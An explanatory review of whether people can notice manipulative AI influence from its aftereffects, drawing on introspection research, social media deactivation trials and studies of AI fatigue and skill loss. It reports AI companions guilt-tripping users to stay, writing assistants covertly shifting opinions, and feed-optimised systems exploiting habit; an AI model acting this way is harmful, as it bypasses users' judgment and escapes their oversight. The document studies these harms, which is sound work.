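# Which manipulative AI interactions users can detect from their own aftereffects

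## How influence could leave a trace that the user notices

An AI system manipulates people when it influences them by exploiting or bypassing their judgment instead of informing it. Chatbots, writing tools, recommendation feeds and shopping assistants can all do this, and people vary a good deal in what they notice afterwards. The influence can leave them angry, tired or regretful, or content with a belief or purchase they would not otherwise have arrived at. This difference matters because companies and regulators learn about harmful systems partly from their users, who can complain only about what they have noticed.

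*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot, offered as a friend, partner or confidant, that answers its user's goodbye with "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave." The paper attributes part of the hold such lines have on people to anger. *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 2,582 people in which a writing assistant favored one side of a public issue as it finished users' sentences. The writers' own attitudes moved toward the assistant's position, and most were unaware of the bias and of its influence. Unlike the person whom the companion begs to stay, who has something to be annoyed at, these writers are left with a finished text and an opinion that feels like their own.

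### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers and computer scientists do not agree on a definition of manipulation. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) sort the proposals by whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. Susser and colleagues' well-known account requires both intent and covertness. Defining manipulation by its effect on a person's judgment drops both requirements, with good reason.

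Much AI influence is an unintended by-product of training. Language models learn to produce manipulative language from human writing, which contains plenty of it. Developers may then train a system further on human feedback, such as approval, clicks or watch time. A system can earn that reward by giving people what they want or by changing the people themselves. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a recommender that draws a viewer into a very long video series, which the viewer keeps watching mainly because of the hours already spent. This can happen without any engineer intending it. In their terms, the incentive to change people exists wherever a causal path runs from the system's action, through the person's state of mind, to the system's reward. The incentive grows when training counts reward over many steps, because changes such as addiction take more than one step to develop.

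A system can have an incentive to manipulate users without intending to do so. It may never act on the incentive because it lacks the data or training. Carroll and colleagues reserve "intent" for systems that can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour serves an objective, and there is no agreed way to check for that. Requiring intent is questionable even for manipulation between humans. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom they cite, holds that a manipulator need only pursue an aim while being reckless about the means. The user experiences the effect but can't see the designer's aims or the training objective.

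If manipulation had to be hidden, the pleading companion would not count as manipulative, and by definition people could never notice manipulation. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the European Union's AI law was still in draft, treats covertness as a good proxy for manipulation on average but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases. Harm is also best kept out of the definition. Changing the default on an organ-donor form greatly raises registrations through inertia, which bypasses judgment, yet many people would welcome the result.

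### From a feeling to a report

Anything a person feels or experiences after an interaction because of it, whether seconds or months later, is an aftereffect. An aftereffect that the person notices, such as regret, fatigue, anger or distress, is a felt signal. For a harm to travel from there to an overseer (a company's safety staff, say, or a regulator), the user has to feel it, attribute it to the AI and report it. These steps form a reporting chain, and the losses along it multiply:

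P(overseer hears) = P(felt) × P(attributed, if felt) × P(reported, if felt and attributed)

For illustration, if each step succeeded half the time, one harm in eight would be reported. If any step never succeeded, no harms would be reported, however upset or outspoken the users were. The formula accounts only for missed harms. People also blame an AI for things it did not cause, and those complaints arrive mixed in with the valid ones.

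Signals also differ in when they appear. Irritation at a plea to stay comes during the exchange, while tiredness or the sense of a wasted hour comes just after it. Other signals appear only once someone has lost money or a friend by following advice that sounded sensible. Some come only when access to the AI ends. De Freitas and colleagues note that users of Replika, a companion app, reported grief-like reactions after the app removed its erotic roleplay feature. Those users may not have felt that anything was wrong in the preceding months, and their anger would more naturally be directed at the decision to remove the feature than at whatever had built the attachment.

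Late signals may be strong, but they are harder to trace. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a classic review of how people explain their own behaviour, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) suggest that delay is perhaps the main reason such explanations go wrong. As people forget the true cause, they substitute a stock explanation. The review's more unsettling evidence, however, concerns explanations that people gave within minutes or seconds.

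### Misreading one's own mind

Influence can go undetected from the first step, when a person changes without noticing the change. Nisbett and Wilson describe a close human parallel to the writing assistant, a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their opinions on 30 social issues, including busing schoolchildren to achieve racial integration. A week or two later, they put the students into discussion groups of three who agreed about busing, plus a fourth student who was secretly working for the experimenters and argued persistently for the other side. Most of the students who had favoured busing came out against it, and the opponents softened sharply. The experimenters then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, reminding them that they had the first questionnaire and would check. A control group that had not been exposed to the persuasion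 remembered accurately, but the persuaded students did not, and those who had favoured busing remembered having been, on average, against it. None of them said that the discussion had changed their position, and several thought it had supported the view they thought they had always held.

At other times people know what they chose or felt but name the wrong cause. Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position, and when the interviewer asked about it, almost everyone denied that it had mattered. In another of their studies, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" were later more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such word pairs, the cue raised the rate of the expected answer from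 10% to 20%. The students explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

Asking people directly about the cause does not solve the problem. When asked, about a third of those students agreed that the word pairs had probably affected them, but their answers matched the actual effects poorly. For some words nobody reported an influence, while for others the number who did was as high as 244% of the number estimated to have been influenced. People also report influences that did not occur. When a power saw ran in the hall during a film, 55% of viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings of the film, though the group's ratings were no lower than those of viewers who watched without the noise. Carroll and colleagues likewise worry that asking people whether an AI system changed their behaviour may itself push them toward saying yes.

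Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who don't know what influenced them can still answer fluently because they judge which causes are plausible, using theories from their culture, rather than consulting a memory of the mental process. To test this, Nisbett and Bellows had women read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five facts, including the applicant's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at the interview. The readers rated the applicant and said how each fact had swayed them. Other women, who saw no file, guessed how such facts would sway a person. Having made the judgment themselves gave the readers no advantage over the guessers. On the applicant's intelligence, where everyone knows what ought to count, the readers' accounts correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the guesses 0.98. On how much they liked her, the readers' correlation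 was −0.31, and the guessers did about as badly.

Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people name a cause correctly when it is prominent and plausible and has few plausible rivals. If a stranger walks up and hits someone, that person will know exactly why they dislike the stranger. Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that the causes people named may sometimes have mattered more than the one under study.

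*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence against the claim that people know no more about their own choices than an onlooker does. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes, and then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The stated weights correlated with those that a computer model recovered from the choices at 0.80 and 0.86 on average in two studies of homes, and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices and were paid for accuracy did worse at estimating the weights. But every attribute was on the screen and was a respectable reason for choosing, such as the size of a home. Morris and colleagues did not test hidden influences that would be implausible as reasons, such as the effect of a stocking's position on a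 table on how much people admire its weave.

Nisbett and Wilson themselves offer a more basic reply. People know their current sensations, and know more than any observer about their own emotions, evaluations and plans, but they lack access to the process that produced these. On this view, a user's report that "I feel awful after these chats" deserves more credence than the user's explanation of why. Even people's knowledge of their own feelings has gaps, though. In an experiment by Valins and Ray, people afraid of snakes looked at pictures of snakes while hearing what they believed was their own heartbeat staying calm. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a comparison group did, but when asked, they did not report less fear.

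### The swapped photographs

Nisbett and Wilson could show errors only by comparing groups. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to show them in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used sleight of hand with a concealed second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

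Participants spotted 13% of the swaps at the time. They spotted no more than 27% even when they had unlimited time to choose and the faces were clearly dissimilar. When the researchers counted every form of detection, including what people said in interviews afterwards, the total was no more than 26% across all conditions. Participants explained their choice of faces they had actually rejected with as much confidence, detail and emotion as their choice of faces they had picked. Some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this effect choice blindness.

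Participants may have noticed the swaps but been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out, but later work makes that less certain. In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a computerised replication in Singapore, participants mentioned 16.9% of swaps immediately, but after a general question about problems with the task, 75% of participants had reported something. The gap was similar in *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, where 18.9% of swaps were detected immediately and 60.9% at some point.

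Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested whether people notice swaps that they don't report. They ran the task on a computer with 64 people and tracked their pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs. With colour photographs, participants correctly picked out 83% of the swaps they hadn't mentioned during the task. With black-and-white faces, which were closer to the original experiment, they picked out 29%. Pupils widened at both mentioned and unmentioned swaps, though researchers in an earlier eye-tracking study had interpreted the same widening as mental effort without awareness.

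Choice blindness therefore looks weaker than it did in 2005, at least for memorable pictures, but it has not vanished. Even after learning of the trick, participants failed to identify about seven in ten of the face swaps they had not mentioned. It is unclear how many of these they had missed and how many they had noticed but forgotten. They may also have identified some swaps only by inferring them after the fact.

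People's reasons for staying silent are more useful here than the percentages. Of 13 participants who had mentioned some swaps but not others, 11 said they had thought they pressed the wrong key. They had felt the mismatch but misattributed it to their own error. Nine of the ten who never mentioned a swap had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. They had noticed the mismatch, identified roughly the right cause, and seen nothing to report. An overseer who counted complaints would have missed every swap that people let pass for either reason, and would have concluded that those who never spoke up had noticed nothing.

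### Why pressure is easier to trace than a changed opinion

Psychologists use the word reactance for the anger and resistance people feel when their freedom to choose is threatened. An AI companion's plea when a user says goodbye can provoke this anger, and it meets every condition Nisbett and Wilson set for identifying a cause correctly, because it is prominent, comes seconds before the anger, and is a form of guilt-tripping, which is a familiar reason to be angry. People also know something about how sales tactics work, which marketing scholars call persuasion knowledge. Nisbett and Wilson give the example that a ballplayer endorses an aftershave because its maker pays him, and anyone who knows this can discount his praise.

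A changed opinion is harder to trace to the AI, because it need not hurt and users can easily credit it to their own thinking. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with AI shift from drawing ideas out of memory to evaluating and elaborating the AI's ideas. If so, writers have approved every suggestion they keep, which gives them good reason to regard it as their own. Some influences also work only while nobody notices them. Nisbett and Wilson point out that shoppers who knew an item's position was swaying them would correct for it, and the effect would disappear. Pressure can still work after a user notices it, since an angry user may stay to argue. Persuasion knowledge covers the tactics that people have already learned to recognise. Most adults have dealt with a pushy salesman, but far fewer have had reason to consider whether their autocomplete favours a particular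 view.

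## Regret and lost time in phone and social media use

Researchers have studied regret over time lost to a phone for longer than most other aftereffects that users feel. They began writing about "internet addiction" more than two decades ago. *Self-Control in Cyberspace* (2019) recounts how the discussion has since widened from a minority with serious problems to the daily struggles of most users, and cites a survey in which 64% of smartphone users felt they overused their phones and 60% wanted to change their habits. Because phones log what their owners do, researchers can check what users say about their use against what they did. Economists have also paid tens of thousands of people to stay off Facebook or Instagram for a while, which lets researchers compare what users say with how they felt without the apps.

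Regret alone is weak evidence of manipulation. A recommendation feed can manipulate people into staying longer than they intended, but people also stay too long without being manipulated. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) asked a sample of Americans which activities they did too much or too little. Social media and smartphone use were in the top five, alongside exercise, retirement saving and healthy eating, and people can exercise too little even when nobody has designed anything to discourage them.

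### What people gained by leaving

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial with roughly 1,700 Facebook users, in which one group deactivated their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This group spent about an hour a day less on Facebook, watched more television alone, and saw more of their friends and family. Their score on a survey-based index of well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one person's score and the average).

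Before the 2020 presidential election, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, ran a trial about 20 times as large, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27% of participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for one. Because the control group also deactivated, they too saw themselves as part of a deactivation study. This made it less likely that the six-week group would report feeling better merely because the researchers seemed to expect it. Afterwards, participants reported how often in the past four weeks they had felt happy, depressed or anxious. The longer break improved the combined score by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.041 for Instagram users. The Instagram result was no longer statistically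 significant after a correction for the many outcomes in the study.

Suppose one person is picked at random from each Facebook group. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.060 means the person who stayed away longer will have the better score about 52 times in 100, against 50 if staying away did nothing. Moods vary far more than that for other reasons, so hardly anyone could detect the average effect by watching their own feelings. Some people may gain much more than the average. Exploratory analysis traced the Facebook effect mainly to people over 35 and the Instagram effect to women under 25. Researchers now use the same design to study AI assistants, as in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

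### How much use people would not have chosen in advance

Regret can be widespread even when mood changes little, since people may simply mind losing the hours. To measure those hours, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements in 2020 and had them install an Android app that logged their screen time. The final sample was 1,933 people. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which together took up 153 minutes of the average participant's day. At the outset, 42% said they used their phones the right amount and 0.5% said too little. The rest said too much, and on average wished they had used them 34% less.

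The researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of those apps over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. It still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This persistence is a sign of habit formation, in which using something now makes people want it more later.

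A second random draw decided who could set their own daily time limits. A limit took effect the next day, and in most cases the user could not override it immediately. Nobody paid them to use the feature, but 89% set limits that would have cut into their normal use. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. People who limit the next day's scrolling expect to be tempted to scroll more than they now think they should, which economists call a self-control problem.

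From these results, Allcott and colleagues estimated how much people would use the apps if they always behaved as they would have chosen in advance. They treated the limits as removing temptation, so the drop in use gives temptation's immediate effect. Habit then adds to it. By their estimates, an extra minute a day over three weeks leads to about 0.34 extra minutes a day in the next three weeks, and that boost shrinks to about 30% of its size with each further period. Added up, this comes to 0.34 ÷ (1 − 0.30), or about 0.49 extra minutes for each original minute. The extra minutes strengthen the habit in turn, which gives

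long-run effect = immediate effect ÷ (1 − 0.49) ≈ 2 × immediate effect

The model starts from the limits' effect in their first three weeks, which was slightly larger than the 22-minute average. It estimates that self-control problems account for 48 minutes of use a day, or 31% of the total.

The 31% figure depends on assumptions about demand and about how habits fade, and it comes from volunteers in the first months of the pandemic. It also averages over very different people. In *Digital addiction*, a later policy brief, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems accounted for under 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%. The experiment varied payments and limits but did not change the apps, so the 31% combines any effect of the apps' design with the trouble people would have had putting down anything entertaining.

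The payments improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better and were less distracted. Happiness, life satisfaction, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. People who regret their phone use may therefore be right about a harm that would not show up in answers to questions about mood.

Regret can also grow when use does not. The group told that payments would start in three weeks barely cut back in the meantime. Yet by the end of those weeks, its members reported more signs of addiction than the control group and a stronger wish to use their phones less. Allcott and colleagues suggest that they had hoped to cut back early and had failed. If so, their goal had changed while their behaviour stayed nearly the same, and an overseer tracking complaints would have thought the apps had got worse.

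### Absorbed scrolling and what people remember of it

People regret some kinds of phone use more than others. The average participant in the phone-limit experiment wanted to spend 22% less time on Facebook, the same amount on email, news and maps, and slightly more on calls, music and podcasts.

Feeds can absorb people so deeply that they lose track of time and later recall little of what they saw. Researchers call this normative dissociation, where "normative" means that it is an ordinary experience rather than a sign of illness. *Design Frictions on Social Media* (2024) examined it in a small experiment with 30 people, 53% of whom agreed that they spent longer on social media than they had intended and lost track of time while doing so. Only half said they remembered most of the content, though 70% thought it important to remember it. When the researchers required a reaction to every post,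 participants reported remembering much more. One man disliked the requirement because he was a "lurker" who preferred to stay unseen.

After an absorbing session on their phone, someone can look at the clock and regret the time they spent. If they have forgotten most of the posts they saw, they will find it harder to say which ones kept them there or left them gloomy. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) used a language model that can read images to analyse 34,000 smartphone screenshots, which show what was on the screen without relying on anyone's memory.

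### Reported minutes against logged minutes

People are also poor judges of how long they spend on digital media. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Discrepancies*, pooled 106 effect sizes from studies that compared people's estimates of their media use with device logs. The two were moderately correlated, at about 0.38, and the estimates were rarely accurate. Questionnaires about problematic use correlated even more weakly with logged use.

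If the correlation between estimated and logged screen time is 0.38 and both are normally distributed, a user whose estimate is one standard deviation above average has about a one in three chance of below-average logged use. A correlation of that size can reveal a pattern across thousands of people, but a clinician or a safety team can infer little from a single user's estimate.

The errors may not be random either. In an essay for Flux, one of the meta-analysis's authors cites evidence that psychologically distressed people estimate their use even less accurately than others do. If a survey links distress to heavy reported use, the link could partly reflect the effect of distress on people's estimates.

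Reminding people of their past use helps them predict their future use. Before asking people in the phone-limit experiment for predictions, the researchers told them how much they had used the apps over the previous three weeks. The control group's predictions fell short by only 6.1 minutes a day on average, or about 4%. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in that average, but it is still much smaller than unaided recall would suggest.

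Phone logs have also corrected earlier findings about how people spend the time they save by deactivating social media. Those findings relied on participants' own accounts. When Allcott and colleagues tracked phones directly in 2020, participants spent most of the time freed from Facebook, and all of the time freed from Instagram, on other apps. The small improvement in mood among Instagram users therefore came without extra time away from the phone, and probably had more to do with how Instagram differs from the apps that replaced it.

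People can be right to regret how long they scrolled even if they don't know whether it was 90 minutes or 150. Scores on problem-use questionnaires correlate only weakly with phone logs. People may misjudge how badly off they are, or the harm may depend more on what they do on the phone than on how long they do it, but the correlation can't show which explanation is right.

### Whether regret changed behaviour

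Regret alone seems to have had little effect on phone use. More than half the participants in the phone-limit experiment thought they used their phones too much, yet the control group's use of the apps stayed fairly steady. Participants who could set limits cut back, and they were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks. But they often postponed their limits when they reached them, and about half of the screen time they saved went to other apps.

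Telling people to limit their use without enforcing the limit works less well. *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments that Abigail Bradley, Andrea Howard and colleagues at Carleton University ran with more than 870 young adults. In the first three, 644 iPhone owners sent in weekly screenshots of their screen time. At the start, they spent nearly three hours a day on social media. The researchers told some of them to keep to 30 minutes a day for three weeks, but those participants cut their use by only about 12 to 29 minutes. Just 10% of the people in the capped groups who provided follow-up data stayed under 30 minutes for even one week (ConsumerAffairs, 2026). In the fourth experiment, which had a one-hour cap, more than half missed the target on all 21 days.

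The caps did not improve well-being, but hardly anyone kept to them, so the experiments are weak evidence about what a large reduction would do. Dolan also cites a 2025 meta-analysis of 32 randomised trials that found a modest average gain from restricting social media, and other reviews that put the effect near zero.

Motivation may explain some of the disagreement. Howard, quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn’t Improve Well-Being* (2026), sees no reason to expect a cap to work for young adults who are not especially keen to change. In another experiment, which PsyPost describes, distressed participants with a one-hour cap cut their use in half, by 78 minutes a day, and became less lonely. Similarly, both the payments and the limits in *Digital Addiction* helped people two to three times as much if they started with an above-average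 wish to restrict their use or above-average signs of addiction. Regret is therefore informative, since what people said beforehand helped to predict who would benefit. But the benefit was also measured by survey answers, many of them about the same habits people had complained of.

It is less clear whether people had to quit to learn what quitting was worth. After four weeks away, participants in the 2018 trial used Facebook much less than before and put a lower money value on it. Allcott and colleagues suggest that the usual way of valuing the platform may therefore overstate its benefit to users. The participants may have discovered that they did not miss it, but a weakened habit would produce much the same result. In *Digital Addiction*, people also kept their use down after the payments stopped. They had predicted this fairly accurately but hadn't acted on that knowledge. Cutting back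 early would have made the paid weeks easier, yet their early reduction was only 12% of what the model predicts for people who plan ahead. Leaving probably didn't teach people about the average gain in mood, which is too small for one person to notice.

Some people stay on a platform they dislike because everyone else is there. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on TikTok and Instagram with college students, who made choices with real money at stake. Both platforms left students better off by the standard measure, which assumes that everyone else keeps using the platform. That measure ignores the harm a popular platform does to people who are not on it, such as exclusion from their friends' social lives. Once the researchers counted this harm, the platforms' overall value turned negative, and many active users preferred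 that the platforms not exist. Such a user might open Instagram every day, turn down money to quit while others stay, and perhaps even rate it well in a satisfaction survey.

### Regret over hours and awareness of changed views

Even people who regret their use may blame themselves before they blame an app. Economists call this a "self-control problem", and many users see it in much the same way. In one of the Carleton experiments, the researchers asked a group to limit the three apps they felt most influenced their mental health. Participants largely named the apps they used most. They may have been right, but heavy use is also the most obvious thing to blame. Others hold the companies responsible, and thousands of lawsuits allege that social media platforms are addictive by design. Allcott and colleagues note that the March 2026 decision in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and Google liable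 for addictive design.

Those disputes are over compulsive use. Users can notice lost time by comparing the clock on their phone with when they meant to stop, but they have a harder time noticing what a feed has done to their opinions. In the 2018 trial, people who left Facebook became less politically polarised and knew less about the news than the control group. The researchers could see both changes by comparing the two groups. Participants had only their memory of what they used to think, which had been unreliable for the students in the busing experiment.

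Researchers have also asked much more about time than about opinions. The addiction questionnaire in *Digital Addiction* has 16 questions about problems such as lost sleep, procrastination and using the phone longer than intended, but none is about whether the phone has changed its owner's beliefs. A person who spends ten pleasant minutes a day on a feed that steadily shifts their politics could score zero on every question. Someone else could cut their scrolling from three hours a day to one and stop regretting it, but still get most of their views from the remaining hour.

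## Fatigue and lost skill after using AI

Tiredness is easier to notice than a changed opinion, but most of the research links it to how much people have to read, answer and check. If manipulative AI tired people more than other AI does, companies and regulators could treat complaints of exhaustion as a simple warning sign. People may not notice when using AI slows their work or weakens their skills.

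### What surveys of social media fatigue measure

*The development and validation of a social media fatigue scale* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2021) defines social media fatigue as a tendency to withdraw from social media because of feeling overwhelmed, and its questionnaire covers thoughts, behaviour and emotions. Other researchers use shorter scales, such as the four statements in *Driven by fatigue and fear*, a study of why people put their smartphones aside. One of them is "I find it hard to relax after continuous use of social media". Because the statement includes the cause, anyone who agrees with it both reports a feeling and attributes it to social media. Such a survey can't show how many tired people would have made the connection themselves.

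*Social Media Fatigue and Discontinuous Usage* (Liu, Mohamad and Azlan, 2025) pooled 107 studies with 57,865 participants. Fatigue correlated most strongly with communication overload, or having more messages than one can keep up with (0.55), followed by complicated technology (0.50) and too much information (0.48). Fear of missing out and privacy worries had the weakest correlations, at about 0.35 each. Manipulation was not among the seven possible causes analyzed. Results varied a great deal between studies, and similarly worded survey questions may account for some of the correlation. For example, *Driven by fatigue and fear* measured information overload partly with the statement "I am often distracted by the excessive information on social media". Someone fed up with social media will probably agree with that and also say they find it hard to relax.

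Tired users tend to cut back, take breaks or quit, and fatigue correlated with these at 0.50. This tendency may be weakest among the most addicted users. *A Meta-Analytical Review of the Determinants of Social Media Discontinuance Intentions* (2023) found that addiction was associated with fatigue but not significantly with an intention to stop. People who got more gratification from a platform reported less fatigue, so an AI that manipulated people while keeping them pleased might leave them less tired than average.

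### Exhaustion from supervising AI at work

*When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,488 US workers at large companies. The researchers, from Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside, gave the name "AI brain fry" to mental exhaustion from using or overseeing AI tools. Of the workers who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it, according to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026). They described a buzzing feeling, mental fog and headaches. ITPro reports rates of 26% in marketing, 18% in software development and about 9% among managers. The question asked whether workers had *ever* had mental fatigue from AI use beyond their cognitive capacity, so a single episode counted the same as a daily problem. Like the social media scales, the question also named the cause for respondents.

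Fatigue varied with the kind of AI use. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *‘AI brain fry’ is real* that work needing close oversight, such as reading and interpreting text a model had written, was associated with 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Workers said their productivity rose with up to three AI tools and fell sharply with four or more. Using AI to take over routine tasks can reduce exhaustion. These are associations from one survey, and overwork may lead people both to use more tools and to get more tired.

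Other groups also complain about having to check AI output. In *Defining AI Fatigue in Academic Contexts* (2026), 310 participants described strain from the volume of AI output and from repeatedly verifying it. In *Generative AI Use, Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Risk, and Physician Burnout and Fulfillment*, Chinese physicians' use of generative AI did not correlate directly with burnout. In interviews, the physicians said that AI saved them time on drafting and finding information, but that they then had to audit its output.

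Reading and checking may not account for all of the strain. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026) used EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, to estimate the mental load of people programming with AI. The estimated load was higher with an AI agent that edits the code than with AI that leaves the edits to the programmer, but the difference was smaller while people read the code and the AI's output.

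Tiredness from checking an AI's output is very weak evidence of manipulation and may even be evidence against it, because checking is how people catch a slanted summary or a false claim. An employee who verifies every paragraph may go home more tired than a colleague who accepts a biased draft unchecked. Letting a biased writing assistant finish one's sentences also takes little effort.

### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

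People can also misjudge a cost that they have every opportunity to observe. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For nearly every task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. The researchers measured the effect as

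change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI disallowed) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would cut the time they spent on tasks by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The measured time was 19% longer with AI than without it.

The developers had logged the times themselves, so they may have known how long each task took and still misjudged the effect of AI. Nobody did the same task both with and without AI, so they had to imagine the version they hadn't done to judge the difference. Their estimates afterwards were close to their forecasts, and outside experts in economics and machine learning had also predicted large savings. The developers may have relied on a plausible theory, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. Nobody had manipulated them into believing that AI saved them time, but they still believed it after about 30 hours of recorded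 work each.

The slowdown is out of date. METR (2026) began a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for developers from the first trial (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but the data probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had left out tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR concluded in its February 2026 progress report that recent models speed developers up materially.

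It is less clear whether developers still misjudge the size of the effect. When METR surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier error, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public output of two, and judged that both had overstated the gain. But METR knows of only one study that compared the same people's estimates with their measured times, the 2025 trial of 16 developers.

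### Skill and persistence after the help stops

Solving a problem for someone who asks can leave them less able to solve the next one, even though it isn't manipulation. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that tested this. In the largest, with a final sample of 585, participants worked on fraction problems either alone or with an AI assistant that could give them the answers. Both groups then worked on three more problems without the assistant. People who had used it solved 71% of these, compared with 77% in the control group. They also skipped 10%, compared with 7%, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

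The gaps were larger in an earlier version of the experiment, where the AI group solved 57% of the test problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the screening may have kept weaker participants in the AI group, because they could pass by copying the assistant's answers. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group solved 76% of the final questions and skipped 8%, while the control group solved 89% and skipped 1%. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes and the tests followed immediately, so the effects might have faded by the next day or grown with daily use.

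Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports a similar loss among 52 mostly junior software engineers learning an unfamiliar programming library. Engineers with an AI assistant scored 50% on a quiz minutes later, and those without one scored 67%. The largest gap in scores was on debugging questions, which test the skill people need to catch an AI's mistakes. Engineers with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, a difference that could be due to chance.

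AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%, on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. Students who used AI to explain concepts did better than those who had it write for them, and Anthropic found a similar pattern among its engineers. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of such experiments, cautions that participants chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for more explanations may have done better because they were more able or motivated.

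Contractor and Reyes also asked students how much AI had changed, or would have changed, their test scores. The average answer from students who were allowed to use AI was close to the measured effect, while the control group overestimated it. So users don't always misjudge how AI affects them, at least on average. The scores in the other two studies don't show whether people noticed that they had learned less or were giving up sooner.

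Users may notice an aftereffect but blame the wrong cause. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, so that working alone feels harder. If so, the obvious explanation for the extra effort users feel would be that the problem is difficult. One developer in METR's follow-up complained "my head's going to explode" from doing too much without AI, which a company would probably count as praise for its product. The developer compared the experience to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

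### How far tiredness should raise suspicion

To be useful as a warning, a feeling has to be common after manipulation and much rarer without it. The fatigue surveys did not compare manipulative sessions with ordinary ones, so the figures here are invented. Suppose that 10% of sessions with an AI system are manipulative. Suppose also that 30% of the manipulative sessions leave the user tired, and so do 25% of the ordinary ones. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly tiredness points to manipulation:

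likelihood ratio = 30% ÷ 25% = 1.2

odds before = 10 ÷ 90 ≈ 0.111

odds after = 0.111 × 1.2 ≈ 0.133

probability after = 0.133 ÷ (1 + 0.133) ≈ 12%

If a user feels tired after a session, the probability that it was manipulative therefore rises from 10% to about 12%. Out of 1,000 sessions, 30 of the 100 manipulative ones and 225 of the 900 ordinary ones leave the user tired, so only 30 of the 255 tiring sessions are manipulative.

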